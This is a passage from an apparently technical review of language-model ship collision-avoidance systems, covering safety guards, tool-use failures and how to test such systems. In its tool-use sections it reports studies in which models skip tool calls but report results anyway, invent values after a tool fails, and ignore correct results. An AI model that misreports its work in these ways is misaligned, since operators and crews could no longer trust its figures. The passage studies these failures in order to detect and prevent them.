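For the head-on example, let *h* be the distance between the ships minus 556 metres, and let *α* be 0.005 per second. At the present range the condition allows the ships to close at up to 10.8 metres per second, and they are closing at 4.8, so the filter does nothing. If it can change only own ship's speed, it starts slowing the ship at about 1,520 metres. By about 1,090 metres own ship must have stopped, because the target alone is closing at 2.7 metres per second. After that, only going astern would satisfy the condition. The mathematics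 guarantees safety only while the ship can meet the condition, so the designer has to model its stopping and turning realistically.

The safe set also has to be in the right place. *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline* (Xu, Park and colleagues, 2026) simulates a car at a crossroads with one other vehicle. The system, which uses no language model, estimates whether the other driver will go straight, left or right. If the most likely path carries a collision risk above 1%, the system shrinks the rectangle of road that the car may occupy, and a filter keeps the car inside. The car had no collisions in 100 trials, compared with 36 for a planner that assumed the other vehicle would drive straight at a constant speed. (No collisions in 100 trials is consistent with a true rate of about 3%.) When a random guess replaced the estimate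 of the other driver's intention, the car collided in 29 of 100 trials. The software still found a permitted action on every cycle, but the rectangle it kept the car inside wasn't safe.

Caution had a drawback in these trials too, as the car took 1.9 times as long to cross as it would have on an empty road. Another planner, which built the safety margins into its search for a path, collided in 10 trials and failed to get across in 32 more, mostly because the margins it required were wider than the lane.

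The third kind of guard hands control to a conventional controller. Patil and colleagues' planner could serve as that controller on ships. It considers only targets whose DCPA and TCPA fall below set limits, and uses the COLREGs to determine which side to pass each one on. It then picks the permitted velocity closest to the ship's preferred velocity, or stops the ship if no velocity is permitted. In two simulated encounters, it took at most six milliseconds and kept own ship at least 552 metres from other vessels.

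Stopping is a natural last resort for a car, but it can work poorly at sea. If own ship could stop instantly in the head-on example, the oncoming ship would pass at 124 metres instead of 166. The closest approach would come after 17 minutes instead of 9.4, but the delay helps only if somebody uses the extra time. Some filters address this by accepting an action only if a backup controller could still keep the system safe afterwards.

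| Guard | What it guarantees | What it assumes about sensors | What it assumes about motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based override | The ship never starts an action that the rules forbid | The quantities in the rules are correct | The rules cover the ways in which the ship can get into danger |
| Safety filter | A ship that starts in the safe set stays there | Errors stay within the margin built into the set | The model of both ships is accurate, and a permitted action always exists |
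| Conventional fallback | The ship behaves as safely as the fallback controller | The monitor detects trouble early | Enough time and room remain for the fallback to work |

None of the three works when data are frozen or missing. Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single guard can be enough, because the facts it needs become available at different times. A program can check a plan against the user's instructions before departure, but it can check the surroundings only on arrival and the ship's motion only during the manoeuvre. They propose a separate layer for each check. If each layer works with a probability of 99%, all three work with a probability of at least 97%, even if their failures are related. Measuring each layer's probability is hard, and they list it as an open problem.

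### A language model as the guard

In *SARAD* (2026), Wu, Cui and colleagues use a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, to predict collisions on a simulated four-lane motorway. A larger language model, Qwen-Plus, suggests actions to a program that is learning to drive by trial and error. Before the car follows a suggestion, the small model estimates how likely the action is to cause a collision. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, fixed rules take over and make the car brake, keep its lane or restore a safe distance.

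Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the predictor on 20,000 situations from the last three frames before a collision and 20,000 safe ones. Equal numbers help a model learn the difference but distort its probabilities. If only one moment in 1,000 on the road is dangerous, a score of 0.5 from a predictor well calibrated on the training data means a real risk of about 0.1%. The threshold therefore has to come from tests on realistic traffic.

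They also built the same system with a conventional statistical predictor. Late in training, drives lasted 24.9 seconds on average with the language model and 24.4 with the conventional predictor. An ordinary learning program without suggestions or a guard averaged 23.3. The half-second gain from the language model is small and could be due to chance, since the learning curves show one training run per system.

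The averages also show that the car was far from safe. A drive ended with a collision or after 40 seconds. If the lengths are in simulated seconds, which fits the reported rewards, at most 62% of the drives lasted the full 40, so at least 38% ended in a collision. Some of these collisions may have happened without a check, because Wu and colleagues describe the guard as screening the language model's suggestions, which the learning program relies on less and less. They don't report how many collisions the predictor missed or how often it raised a false alarm, the figures that anyone choosing a guard needs most. The results give no evidence that a language model is well suited to predicting collisions from positions and speeds.

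### A guard that measures depth

There is better evidence for a simpler design. In *Successful but Unsafe*, Pham, Luong and Le (2026) studied simulated robots that follow written directions through buildings. Standard tests count a run as a success if the robot stops near its goal, even if it scraped along walls on the way. Across six agents, 38.5–56.8% of successful runs included at least one collision. The simulator normally lets a robot slide along whatever it hits. When Pham and colleagues made obstacles stop the robot instead, success rates fell by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points.

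They then looked for a signal that could warn of a collision within the next three steps, and compared signals by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the signal is higher at a random moment shortly before a collision than at a random other moment, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

Signals taken from the agents' own scores for their possible actions, such as how evenly those scores were spread, ranged from 0.301 to 0.673. A value well below 0.5 is still informative because a guard could reverse the signal, but the direction differed from agent to agent. The clearance ahead, calculated from a depth camera, scored 0.759 to 0.832 on the main benchmark. The robot's record of where it had already got stuck scored higher, at 0.862 to 0.981, but it can't predict a first collision. An agent's confidence in its next move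 is therefore a poor substitute for measured clearance, and a ship designer has no reason to expect a model's confidence in a turn to be a better guide.

Pham and colleagues' guard needs no training. It vetoes a forward step that would leave the robot within five centimetres of an obstacle, or if the robot has already failed to move forward from that spot in that direction. After a veto, it turns the robot to the nearest clear heading, takes one step and returns control to the agent. To avoid trapping the robot, it lets doubtful steps through after three depth vetoes in a row.

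In tests where obstacles stopped the robot, the guard cut the number of steps with a collision by 62–98% across five agents and raised their success rates by 6.9 to 29.3 percentage points. Most of the extra successes were runs in which the robot would otherwise have got stuck. In tests where the robot could slide along obstacles, success rates hardly changed, but the share of runs that succeeded without a collision rose by 4.1 to 12.4 percentage points.

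These results are good for such a simple program, but they have limits. For three agents, the number of separate collisions rose because one long push against a wall became several short bumps. With the guard, the agent ETP-R1 reached its goal in 57.4% of runs, but in only 39.2% without touching anything. When Pham and colleagues gave the guard a perfect map of the obstacles, the contact-free figure rose to 61.3%, so most of the remaining problems came from what the depth camera couldn't detect. Doubling the guard's threshold to ten centimetres raised both figures. A version that used earlier camera frames prevented more collisions but reached the goal less often, apparently because it blocked safe steps. A guard for ships faces a harder problem, because in these buildings only the robot moved, and it could stop instantly.

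### Whether a good guard makes the language model unnecessary

If a guard can keep a ship out of danger by itself, the ship may not need a language model. For ordinary encounters, a planner such as Patil and colleagues' may be enough.

A guard works with distances and speeds, but some hazards depend on what an object means. Christensen and colleagues give the example of a diver-down flag, which marks people under the water. Radar shows the water around the flag as empty. A programmer can add detectors for such flags and for burning boats, but no list of unusual hazards would be complete.

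Their system, Semantic Lookout, combines the two approaches. A fast program checks the camera picture for anything unusual and alerts a human operator. Until the operator takes over, conventional software draws several short paths that stay on open water, and a model that can read images picks one of them or keeps the boat where it is. The model can't invent a path, and the operator can override it at any time. On 40 harbour scenes, the model's choices agreed with people's judgements better than simple geometric rules did, and kept the boat further from fires. Models that replied in under ten seconds interpreted the scenes nearly as well as slower ones. At the closing speed in the head-on example, the gap shrinks by 48 metres in ten seconds.

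Forty scenes are too few to show how often such a model would miss a hazard, and the geometric rules were much simpler than a full conventional planner. A guard wouldn't correct for a missed hazard. If the model overlooks the diver-down flag, a path over the divers still crosses open water and will pass every distance check.

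## Checking for errors in tool use

A guard that checks distances depends on the figures it receives, and these can be wrong even when the estimator works correctly. The agent may never call the estimator, send it the wrong bearing, or receive a good result but use its own guess instead. Each mistake needs a different remedy. To tell them apart afterwards, engineers need a log of the arguments the model wrote, the arguments the software actually used, the raw result with its timestamp, and the final decision.

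| Error | What the log shows | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| No call | The decision gives a DCPA, but no executed call for that target comes before it | Software blocks any manoeuvre without a recent result |
| Wrong tool | The executed call names a tool that doesn't return the quantity needed | Few tools, clearly different names, and only the relevant ones on offer at each step |
| Wrong argument | An argument differs from the sensor record for the same moment | Software fills in the sensor values, and checks units and ranges on the rest |
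| Tool failure | An error or timeout, or a status of OK with an empty, garbled or frozen value | The estimator turns every failure it can detect into an explicit refusal |
| Result ignored | The decision gives a different figure from the result, or none | A program checks that the decision quotes the returned value |
| Result misread | The decision repeats the figure with the wrong unit, sign or ship | Labelled outputs, and the same comparison by program |
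| Wrong result trusted | Nothing unusual, unless the log also holds a figure from another source | A second, independent estimate |

Many lists of tool errors include mistakes in calling a tool but not mistakes in using its result. The survey *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) describes one such list, with seven types of error, such as wrong argument names and repeated calls.

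### Skipped calls

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) examined where tool use fails by giving 19 models 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and property. In 750 of them, the model needed a tool, and the tool returned an invented value that differed from the one the model was likely to remember from training. An answer with the remembered value therefore showed that the model had skipped the tool or ignored its result. The other 250 tasks needed no tool. A fixed rule and two language models labelled each answer by majority vote.

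The best model, Grok 4.3, called the tool and used the result properly in 86.33% of the 750 tasks. It skipped the call in 11.80%, ignored the result in 1.74% and added invented details in 0.13%. For 18 of the 19 models, skipped calls outnumbered all other failures combined. The exception, Llama 3.1 8B, ignored the result in 30.43% of the tasks. It also called a tool in 98.39% of the tasks that needed none, so frequent tool calls are not evidence that a model uses the results.

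These rates may overstate the problem for a ship. A model can't have memorized the DCPA of an encounter that has just begun, and the OpenAI and Anthropic models tested (GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5) are not current flagships. But even a 1% skip rate would matter for an agent that makes hundreds of decisions on a voyage.

A reader of the final answer can easily miss a skipped call. Two other models, which Soni left out of the ranking, made no clean calls, yet several of their answers named a tool as the source of a plausible value. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, found that agents reported results without running any tool in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. Much of the problem came from the surrounding software, which let the model write a call and a final answer in one output and then ended the run without executing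 the call. Cutting off the model's output as soon as it writes a call would prevent this.

Human markers also missed cases in which the agent had not run a tool. Gurram compared an automatic checker with three people who had a description of each task but not the correct values. The checker and the people disagreed on 18 runs. In eight of these, the agent had run no tool, but the people had accepted its answer.

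*A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (Ke, Yin and colleagues, 2026) predicted skipped calls from the internal activity of six open models before the models wrote anything, with an AUROC of 0.90 to 1.00. Adjusting that activity whenever a detector fired raised the share of tool-requiring tasks with a correct call from 68.9% to 83.1%. This method requires access to the model's internals and still leaves about one task in six without a correct call. Making the call compulsory is simpler and covers every case.

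### Wrong tools and wrong arguments

*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines an invalid call as one that breaks the tool's specification, for example by naming a tool that isn't on the list, leaving out a required input or using the wrong data type. Ordinary software can catch all of these before the call runs.

An agent can make a valid call to the wrong tool. *SHIELDA* (2025) mentions agents that searched for restaurants in a database of research papers because the tool's description was vague. On a ship, the agent might ask for the type of encounter when it needs the DCPA. This should be rare when the agent has only a few clearly named tools.

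Wrong arguments are a bigger worry, because models tend to fill gaps with invented values. In *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025) took 600 correct runs for each of four models and altered the inputs in 15 ways. When they deleted one piece of information from the user's request, the models sent values that no longer fitted the task in 42–59% of cases. Changing only the letter case of labels in the tool's results caused such errors in 1–20% of cases. When the tool's description gave the wrong data types, 20–24% of the calls had values in the wrong format, against at most 7% for any other change. The newest of the four models dates from 2024, so current rates are probably lower, but these errors are another reason to let software fill in the sensor values and to test the tool's description as carefully as its code.

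Xiong and colleagues recommend automatic checks on data types. *Gecko* (2026) adds a language model that judges whether each value is reasonable, such as whether an interest rate is between 0 and 1. The model is instructed to accept a value when in doubt. On a ship, the checker should reject a value when in doubt, because Rule 7 of the collision regulations requires ships to assume a risk of collision if there is any doubt.

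Neither kind of check catches a wrong value that looks normal. To measure the harm, Gurram replaced one argument in an agent's first tool call with a wrong but permitted value, such as another city or a date 180 days off. Across 1,085 pairs of runs with seven models, the share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. The starting rate was high partly because the agents' instructions didn't describe the tools' input formats. When the altered call ran without an error message, the rise was 44.7 percentage points. When a panel of language models graded the same answers against task descriptions, the measured rise was only 2.5 points. Asking another model whether an answer looks right is therefore a poor way to find wrong arguments, and a program has to compare the arguments with the source data instead.

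### A bearing in the wrong reference frame

Such an error can look harmless in the head-on encounter. The radar reports the target at 355.4 degrees relative to own ship's bow. Suppose the estimator expects a bearing in degrees from true north, and the model passes 355.4 without converting it.

The estimator then places the target 219 metres west and 2,717 metres north of own ship, instead of almost due west. With the same relative velocity, *r*·*v* is about −711 and |*v*|² is 23.4, so the TCPA is 30 seconds. By then the target has moved only 147 metres, nearly all of it perpendicular to the line between the ships, and the DCPA is 2,722 metres.

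| | Correct bearing | Relative bearing passed as true |
|---|---|---|
| Bearing from true north (degrees) | 265.0 | 355.4 |
| Where the target appears to be | Almost dead ahead | Off the starboard side |
| DCPA (nautical miles) | 0.09 | 1.47 |
| TCPA (minutes) | 9.4 | 0.5 |
| Predicted range one minute later (metres) | 2,436 | 2,725 |

The estimator works correctly, and its output indicates no danger. A range check passes because 355.4 is a valid true bearing. The right-angled-triangle check on range, DCPA and TCPA also passes because the arithmetic is right. If the agent then quotes 1.47 nautical miles in its decision, that figure matches the tool's output.

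The `closest_approach` specification prevents this error because the software supplies the bearing. Where the model supplies it, several other checks would expose the error. The estimator can return the relative bearing it used, and a program can compare that value, 85.8 degrees, with the radar's 355.4. The radar's own DCPA of 0.09 nautical miles would also contradict the result immediately. Even without these checks, comparing predicted and measured range would show a gap of 289 metres after one minute, with more than eight minutes left to act.

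The size of this error depends on own ship's course. When own ship is heading due north, relative and true bearings are the same, so the error has no effect. A designer who starts every test encounter with own ship heading north, a natural choice in a simulator, would never find it.

### Values invented after a failure

An agent that must call a tool always gets a result, but the result may not be usable. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested how a model responds when it is forced to call a tool that returns nothing it can use. In the main analysis, Gemini 2.5 Flash received 688 requests for exact values from fictional systems, such as an account balance or a sensor reading. It had ordinary instructions to base its answer on the tool's result.

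The model stated a value that the tool's result didn't support, or gave a false reason for declining, in 14.10% of cases. The rate depended largely on whether the tool reported its failure. It was zero in 172 trials with an explicit error or timeout, but 45.3% when the tool reported success with the value blanked out. It was 23.3% for garbled values, 18.6% for out-of-date or unavailable values, and 8.1% for empty results.

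In some of these errors, the model took missing data to mean zero or "none" rather than inventing data. An agent on a ship would make the same mistake if it read an empty target list as "no ships nearby", and in fog nobody on the bridge could correct it by looking out of the window.

The rate fell from 14.10% to 0.87% when the instructions also required the model to write a line marking the retrieval as OK or FAILED before answering, and listed what counts as a failure. Of the 688 answers, 92 improved and one got worse. Telling the model to check the result, without naming a failed state, cut the rate only to 6.54%. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the model needs a permitted alternative to answering. They also found that none of the instructions shipped with nine popular agent frameworks specified what a model should do when a tool fails.

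Other software can also use the line. When the model wrote FAILED, the rest of its answer was honest in at least 99.7% of cases. Answers that left the line out contained an unsupported value 46–49% of the time, so a ship's software should reject any reply without it. Because every tool result in the benchmark was unusable, the experiment can't measure how often the same instruction would make a model reject a good DCPA.

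Preventing silent failures at the source would be even better. The estimator's REFUSED status is meant to do this by turning cases like the 45.3% one into cases like the 0% one. Sethi and colleagues suggest this approach but didn't test it. The model should still have to write its status line, because the estimator won't detect every failure.

### Good results ignored, bad results trusted

In *When to Trust Tools?* (2026), Xu, Ji and colleagues studied models that solve mathematics problems using Python. In one example, the model reasoned its way to 18, Python returned the correct answer of 17, and the model answered 18. Across four models and four sets of problems, this pattern accounted for at least 15% of the wrong answers in every combination. For a model that gets 20% of problems wrong, that is at least 3% of all its answers.

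Their remedy uses the model's confidence in the code it has written. At each position in the code, they take the probability *p* of the model's most likely token, and combine the *n* values as

*C* = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

If *C* is above a threshold, inserted text instructs the model to accept Python's result, and otherwise to rethink. This method raised average accuracy by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points across eight models. But it would transfer badly to a fixed estimator, because there the model writes little more than a track number and could be entirely confident in the number of the wrong ship.

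Soni's results suggest that models may ignore a tool's result more often when they remember a competing figure. Among the 17 models that seldom made needless calls, the fixed rule found ignored results in a median of 12.24% of finance tasks but only 0.68% of cybersecurity tasks. In the finance tasks, remembered share prices could compete with the returned ones. If a competing figure is the cause, a designer shouldn't ask the model to estimate the DCPA before it calls the tool.

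A program can also check that the decision quotes the result. The agent has to give the track number, DCPA, TCPA and measurement time in fixed fields, and the program rejects the decision if they don't match the latest result. Soni's rule similarly flagged answers that left out the returned value, but it was too strict with free text, and the two language-model judges jointly overruled it in 8.4% of cases. Fixed fields should avoid most of this problem. However, a match proves only that the model copied the numbers, and an agent can still quote a dangerously small DCPA, such as 0.09 nautical miles, and hold its course.

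The opposite error is to accept a wrong result. *ToolGate* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that answers questions about images with the help of tools such as object detectors. In 309 cases, the tool was wrong but the model had favoured the right answer before the call. The model switched to a wrong answer after the call in 43 of these cases (13.9%). The figure is rough because a language model judged whether the tools were right, and two rounds of judging disagreed on 35% of the sample.

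In a cleaner follow-up experiment, they inserted a false report that a detector had found no sign of an object plainly visible in the picture. The model gave a probability of 0.993 that the object was visible when the report was truthful, but only 0.142 when it was false. Instructing the model to distrust tools that contradict the image raised the second figure only to 0.461. On a ship's bridge, the equivalent would be a camera that shows another ship ahead while a tracking tool reports no target.

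Wrong numbers are harder to doubt than wrong pictures because nothing in the scene directly contradicts them. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models on 24 multi-step tasks, for a total of 1,920 runs with at most one inserted fault each. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of runs with a plausible wrong value, such as a number shifted by 20–60%. They also reported problems in 26.8% of runs with no inserted fault, so the 58.8% figure overstates how well they spotted wrong values. The models' reasoning variants noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their ordinary versions.

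Warnings do not reliably help models notice tool errors. *Tools Fail* (2024) tested models with a calculator that changed a digit, shifted the magnitude or flipped the sign of the answer, and found that a short warning helped them notice the errors. But those models could see the simple sums and only had to judge the answers. In Kraishan's longer tasks, an instruction to check every result made no difference.

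The system can check its DCPA and TCPA against those the radar already calculates, which takes almost no extra work. A program should make the comparison, because models handle contradictions badly. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 17 models on pairs of nearly identical tasks, one that the agent should complete and one in which it should stop. When the reason to stop was conflicting evidence, the models got both tasks right only 28% of the time on average. When the reason to stop emerged during the task, 74% of the failures came after a tool had already returned the information revealing it. If the two DCPAs differ by more than a set tolerance, the program should therefore use the smaller one and alert the officer, rather than let the model choose between them.

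None of these experiments measured how many errors a second estimate would catch, which depends on how independent it is of the first. The radar's figure would catch the bearing error but not a frozen radar track, because both estimates would start from the same old position. An estimate from the target's AIS broadcast would catch the frozen track if the target's crew has left AIS on.

### Fewer arithmetic errors, more errors of logic

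Using a tool can make a model's reasoning worse, even when the model calls the tool correctly and reads the result correctly. Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, compared seven models with and without Python on 1,000 competition mathematics problems, chosen because code helps with them but isn't enough to solve them. Python raised average accuracy from 37.8% to 43.3%. They then had GPT-5 rate the errors in the working, using only problems with correct final answers. With Python, arithmetic errors became less common, but unjustified steps, unsupported assumptions and invalid strategies became more common in nearly every model.

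Typically, a model used a program to test many cases and treated the pattern as proven. When the researchers read 70 solutions that their measures had marked as high-risk, they found this sort of shortcut in 54.3%. The average effect was modest, though. GPT-5 preferred the working without Python in 52.4% of comparisons, and for two of the seven models it preferred the working with Python. The working also got worse as the number of tool calls rose, but this may be because harder problems need more calls.

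One remedy, telling GPT-4.1 to treat code only as a hint, improved its reasoning but lowered its accuracy from 27.0% to 25.1%, close to the 24.6% it scored with no tool. Another, training the model on pairs of better and worse solutions, improved its reasoning and raised its accuracy slightly, from 27.0% to 27.6%.

Much of this doesn't carry over to navigation. The mathematics paper counts trying many examples as a shortcut, since even a thousand examples don't make a proof. But a navigator needs to find a safe and lawful course, and running fifty courses through the estimator is a sensible way to look for one.

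The point about what the estimator leaves out may carry over, because a DCPA, like the code in those problems, is helpful but not sufficient. In the head-on encounter, a turn to starboard onto 294 degrees gives a DCPA of 0.37 nautical miles, and a turn to port onto 230 degrees gives 0.36. An agent that searches by DCPA alone has almost no reason to prefer one to the other, but the turn to port breaks Rule 14. If own ship turns to port while the target obeys the rule and turns 24 degrees to starboard, both ships swing south and pass within about 30 metres.

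Every number in that decision could be correct. The inputs would pass the range checks, the two estimates would agree, and the agent would quote the result exactly. Only a separate check of the turn against Rule 14 would reveal the error.

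## Testing whether the hybrid design is safer

A system can pass every check on its numbers and still turn the ship the wrong way, so a designer also has to test what the ship does. The test should show whether the estimator makes the language model safer, and whether the two together are safer than a system with no language model. One experiment can answer both questions if it puts four systems, called arms, through the same encounters.

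### The four arms

| Arm | How it decides |
|---|---|
| Model alone | The language model receives positions, courses and speeds as text and does its own arithmetic |
| Hybrid | The same model also has the collision-risk estimator |
| Hybrid with a faulty estimator | The estimator returns wrong figures that look normal |
| Conventional planner | Fixed code chooses a manoeuvre using the working estimator |

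Comparing the hybrid with the model alone is an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to measure what that part contributes. Everything except the estimator has to stay the same, including the sensor data, the steering software and the permitted manoeuvres. The model alone also needs enough tokens to write out its working. If it were limited to 50 tokens, as CORALL's model is, the comparison would make the estimator look more useful than it is.

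Running the ship with a faulty estimator tests whether the model's decisions depend on the figures. If the ship does equally well with wrong figures, the model may be ignoring them, or the encounters may be too simple for the figures to matter. If the ship does worse than with no estimator at all, the difference shows how much depends on catching faults. Giving the fixed-code planner the same wrong figures would also test whether the language model is better at detecting absurd values, which would be a real advantage.

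None of this shows that the ship needs a language model. Suppose that in 1,000 ordinary encounters the language model alone has 60 unsafe outcomes, the hybrid has 20 and the planner alone has 18. A paper that left out the planner could truthfully report that the estimator cut unsafe outcomes by two-thirds, but the ship would be slightly safer with the planner alone. If the hybrid failed in 10 of 50 encounters with unusual hazards and the planner failed in 30, the language model would be worth having in those encounters.

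The planner also needs the same options as the hybrid. In their harbour tests, Christensen and colleagues had the geometric rules and the language model choose from the same set of paths.

A guard can hide differences between the arms by blocking bad manoeuvres from all of them. The tester should therefore record what each system proposed as well as what the ship did.

### Choosing the encounters

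Researchers often use the Imazu problems, 22 standard encounters between own ship and one to three targets. *Development of collision-case-based testing scenarios for validating autonomous ship collision-avoidance algorithms* (Lee, Namgung and Kim, 2025) mentions 20 more complex problems and a later extension to 54. Agyei and colleagues list the starting positions for their version of the 22, in which own ship travels at 25 knots and every target at 10. In case 1, a single target is six nautical miles ahead on the opposite course. In case 22, own ship is overtaking one target while a second converges at 45 degrees and a third crosses at right angles.

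According to the closest-approach formulas, every target in these positions is on course to pass within 0.1 nautical miles of own ship, about 10 to 13 minutes after the start. Because no target would pass safely if left alone, the set can't reveal needless manoeuvres, and a system that turned for every ship it saw would score no worse for it. The set also has no encounters that demand a sudden response. Own ship always starts on a heading of 0 degrees, where relative and true bearings are equal, so confusing them does no harm. Rotating each encounter by a random angle would expose that error with almost no extra work.

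The printed positions also leave some doubt about which side the targets are on. In the paper's equations, a starboard turn increases the coordinate *Y*. The target in case 2 starts at *Y* = −2, so it is to port, and own ship should at first hold its course. On a chart with *X* running across and *Y* running up, the same target appears to starboard, and own ship has to keep clear. A tester has to establish which side the target is on before scoring compliance with the rules.

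Randomly generated encounters can cover far more combinations of angle and speed, including safe ones, but Lee and colleagues object that such encounters are unrealistic. Recorded AIS traffic is more realistic, but it usually comes without weather data, and the recorded ships can't react when the ship being tested does something new. The recordings also consist mostly of encounters that crews resolved successfully.

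Lee and colleagues reconstructed 19 real collisions in South Korean waters between 2019 and 2023, 12 at sea and seven in port. They created more encounters by swapping which vessel counted as own ship. The vessels were 11 to 347 metres long, and one collision happened in a 4.5-knot current. The selection left out fishing boats, pleasure craft, anchored ships and anything slower than four knots, so a tester needs other encounters to cover those.

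Lee and colleagues point out that rule-based sets such as the Imazu problems assume that every ship obeys the rules. The tester has to add ships that don't, such as a give-way ship that holds its course or an oncoming ship that turns to port. The tester should also include sensor faults. The inputs can be cut, frozen and corrupted as in a test of the estimator, but the tester should score what the ship does.

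Testing the design on hazards that nobody programmed for is difficult, because a designer who lists them will probably program for them. Somebody outside the design team should invent the test cases and keep them secret until the test.

### Why single questions miss errors

The easiest way to test a language model is to describe a situation and grade the answer. In a closed-loop test, the agent's actions change the situation it faces next, which exposes errors that build up. Suppose a model is consulted once a minute and always recommends turning five degrees to starboard. Each turn is in the right direction, but together they make the series of small changes that ships should avoid under Rule 8, and the other ship's crew may not notice that the agent's ship is turning.

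*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of build-up in air traffic dialogue. Nine models played the controller for a recorded sightseeing flight over San Francisco Bay, receiving the pilot's 36 transmissions one at a time. The models saw either their own earlier replies or what the real controller had said, depending on the condition. Their instructions also varied, from a brief description of the role to a long list of rules and examples. Each reply received a score from 0 to 1 for how closely its words and their order matched the real controller's.

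With the longest instructions and a sample conversation, the models averaged 0.159 when the conversation history contained their own replies and 0.224 when it contained the true ones. The models had started answering "Roger" to requests that needed a proper instruction, and each "Roger" in the conversation made another more likely. In one run, a model answered "Roger" three times in a row and failed to hand the pilot over to the next airport. With the true history, it handled the same transmission correctly, so a test of single questions would not have revealed the failure.

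The effect was much less general than this example suggests. All nine models did better with the true history under the longest instructions (*p* = 0.004), but the history made no real difference under the shortest. Across all five sets of instructions, the average gain was 0.010, which could be due to chance (*p* = 0.36). Whether errors build up seems to depend on the design, so each ship system needs its own closed-loop test.

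The experiment was also only partly closed-loop, because the pilot's words never changed. A real pilot would have questioned an unhelpful "Roger", which would have taken up radio time but might also have broken the pattern. Ghazanfari and colleagues think their setup understates the consequences of early errors. For the same reason, the targets in a ship simulator should respond to what own ship does.

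Giving the models the true history also had a drawback. The real controller's replies included wind and pressure readings, and models given those replies began to add invented readings. Their average score for avoiding invented information fell from 2.9 to 2.4 out of 5.

### What to measure

| Outcome | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Collisions | Count the encounters in which the hulls touch, using the simulator's true positions |
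| Smallest passing distance | Divide the smallest gap between the hulls by own ship's length |
| Rule compliance | Check each ship's track by program, using criteria fixed before the test |
| Needless manoeuvres | Count turns in encounters that would have been safe if own ship had held its course |
| Delay | Time each decision from the sensor reading to the start of the turn, with the simulator running throughout |
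| Variation | Repeat each encounter and record how often the outcome changes |

Testers have to judge passing distance relative to ship size, because 166 metres is about half the length of a 305-metre tanker but 15 times the length of an 11-metre tug. For ships in port, Lee and colleagues use an ellipse around the ship that ranges from 2 by 0.4 ship lengths to 8 by 3.2, depending on speed. Counting intrusions into such an area gives testers far more data than counting collisions.

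Whether a manoeuvre counts as complying with a rule depends on how the rule's terms are defined. Lee and colleagues put the limit for a head-on encounter at 11.25 degrees from the bow, while other programmers have used 5 or 15, so the tester should report compliance under more than one definition. Some judgements, such as whether a turn came in "ample time", need experienced officers, who should not know which arm of the test they are marking.

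Using a language model to mark replies is risky when they sound professional. Ghazanfari and colleagues had GPT-5.5 mark 4,500 of the air traffic replies. It gave them about 4.1 out of 5 for their use of callsigns but 2.1 for giving the correct instruction. A human expert marked 180 of the replies more generously, raising the average for correctness from 2.89 to 3.79, although the expert could see GPT-5.5's marks. Both found correctness the weakest point. A fluent explanation shouldn't earn any marks for compliance if the track shows that the ship turned the wrong way.

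For delay, the slowest decisions matter more than the typical one. A system that usually answers in one second but occasionally takes a minute has a median delay of about one second, which doesn't reflect the slow decisions.

Running each encounter several times shows whether failures are spread across all encounters or concentrated in some of them. A system that fails 10% of the time might fail in one run out of ten on every encounter, or in every run on a tenth of the encounters. In the first case, the system could fail on any encounter, but in the second, an engineer can investigate or exclude the particular situations where it fails.

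### How many encounters are enough

The 3/*n* rule for calculation errors also works for collisions. The exact 95% bound after *n* independent encounters without a collision is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Encounters without a collision | Highest collision rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 22 | 12.7% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A perfect result on 22 encounters would be consistent with a collision rate of 1 in 8. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 encounters without a collision, or about 4,700 if there is one collision. A system with a true rate of 1 in 3,000 meets that target but has only a 37% chance of completing 3,000 encounters without a collision.

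Running the 22 Imazu problems 100 times each doesn't provide 2,200 independent encounters, because runs of the same problem tend to end the same way. If the correlation between them is 0.5, the 2,200 runs carry about as much information as 44 independent ones:

2,200 / (1 + 99 × 0.5) ≈ 44

Comparing two arms takes fewer encounters than proving a very low collision rate, particularly if both arms face the same ones. Encounters in which both succeed or both fail say nothing about which is better. Suppose the hybrid succeeds in 12 encounters where the model alone fails, and fails in three where the model alone succeeds. If the estimator made no difference, each of these 15 encounters would be equally likely to favour either arm, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3, in either direction, is

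2 × (1 + 15 + 105 + 455) / 2¹⁵ ≈ 0.035

This *p*-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but not by much. If one of the 12 had gone the other way, it would have been 0.12. The count also doesn't measure severity. Twelve avoided rule breaches wouldn't make up for three new collisions, so somebody should look closely at every encounter the estimator made worse.

All of these collision-rate calculations assume that the test encounters are a random sample of what the ship will meet. But experts chose the Imazu problems to be instructive, not to match the frequency of encounters at sea. Passing all 22 shows only that a system can handle those 22, and the 12.7% bound doesn't apply to a voyage. Developers may also have adjusted their systems until they passed. Agyei and colleagues tuned some of CORALL's settings through repeated simulation and stored corrections in the model's memory during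 development. That is sensible engineering, but it makes testing on unfamiliar encounters more important.

A tester can still include many more hard encounters than a ship would normally meet, provided that their real frequency is known. If 95% of encounters are easy and end badly 0.1% of the time, and 5% are hard and end badly 4% of the time, the overall rate is

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 4% ≈ 0.3%

Averaging an equal number of easy and hard encounters would give about 2% instead. No one knows how often unforeseen hazards occur, so their results have to be reported separately.

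### Applying a professional standard

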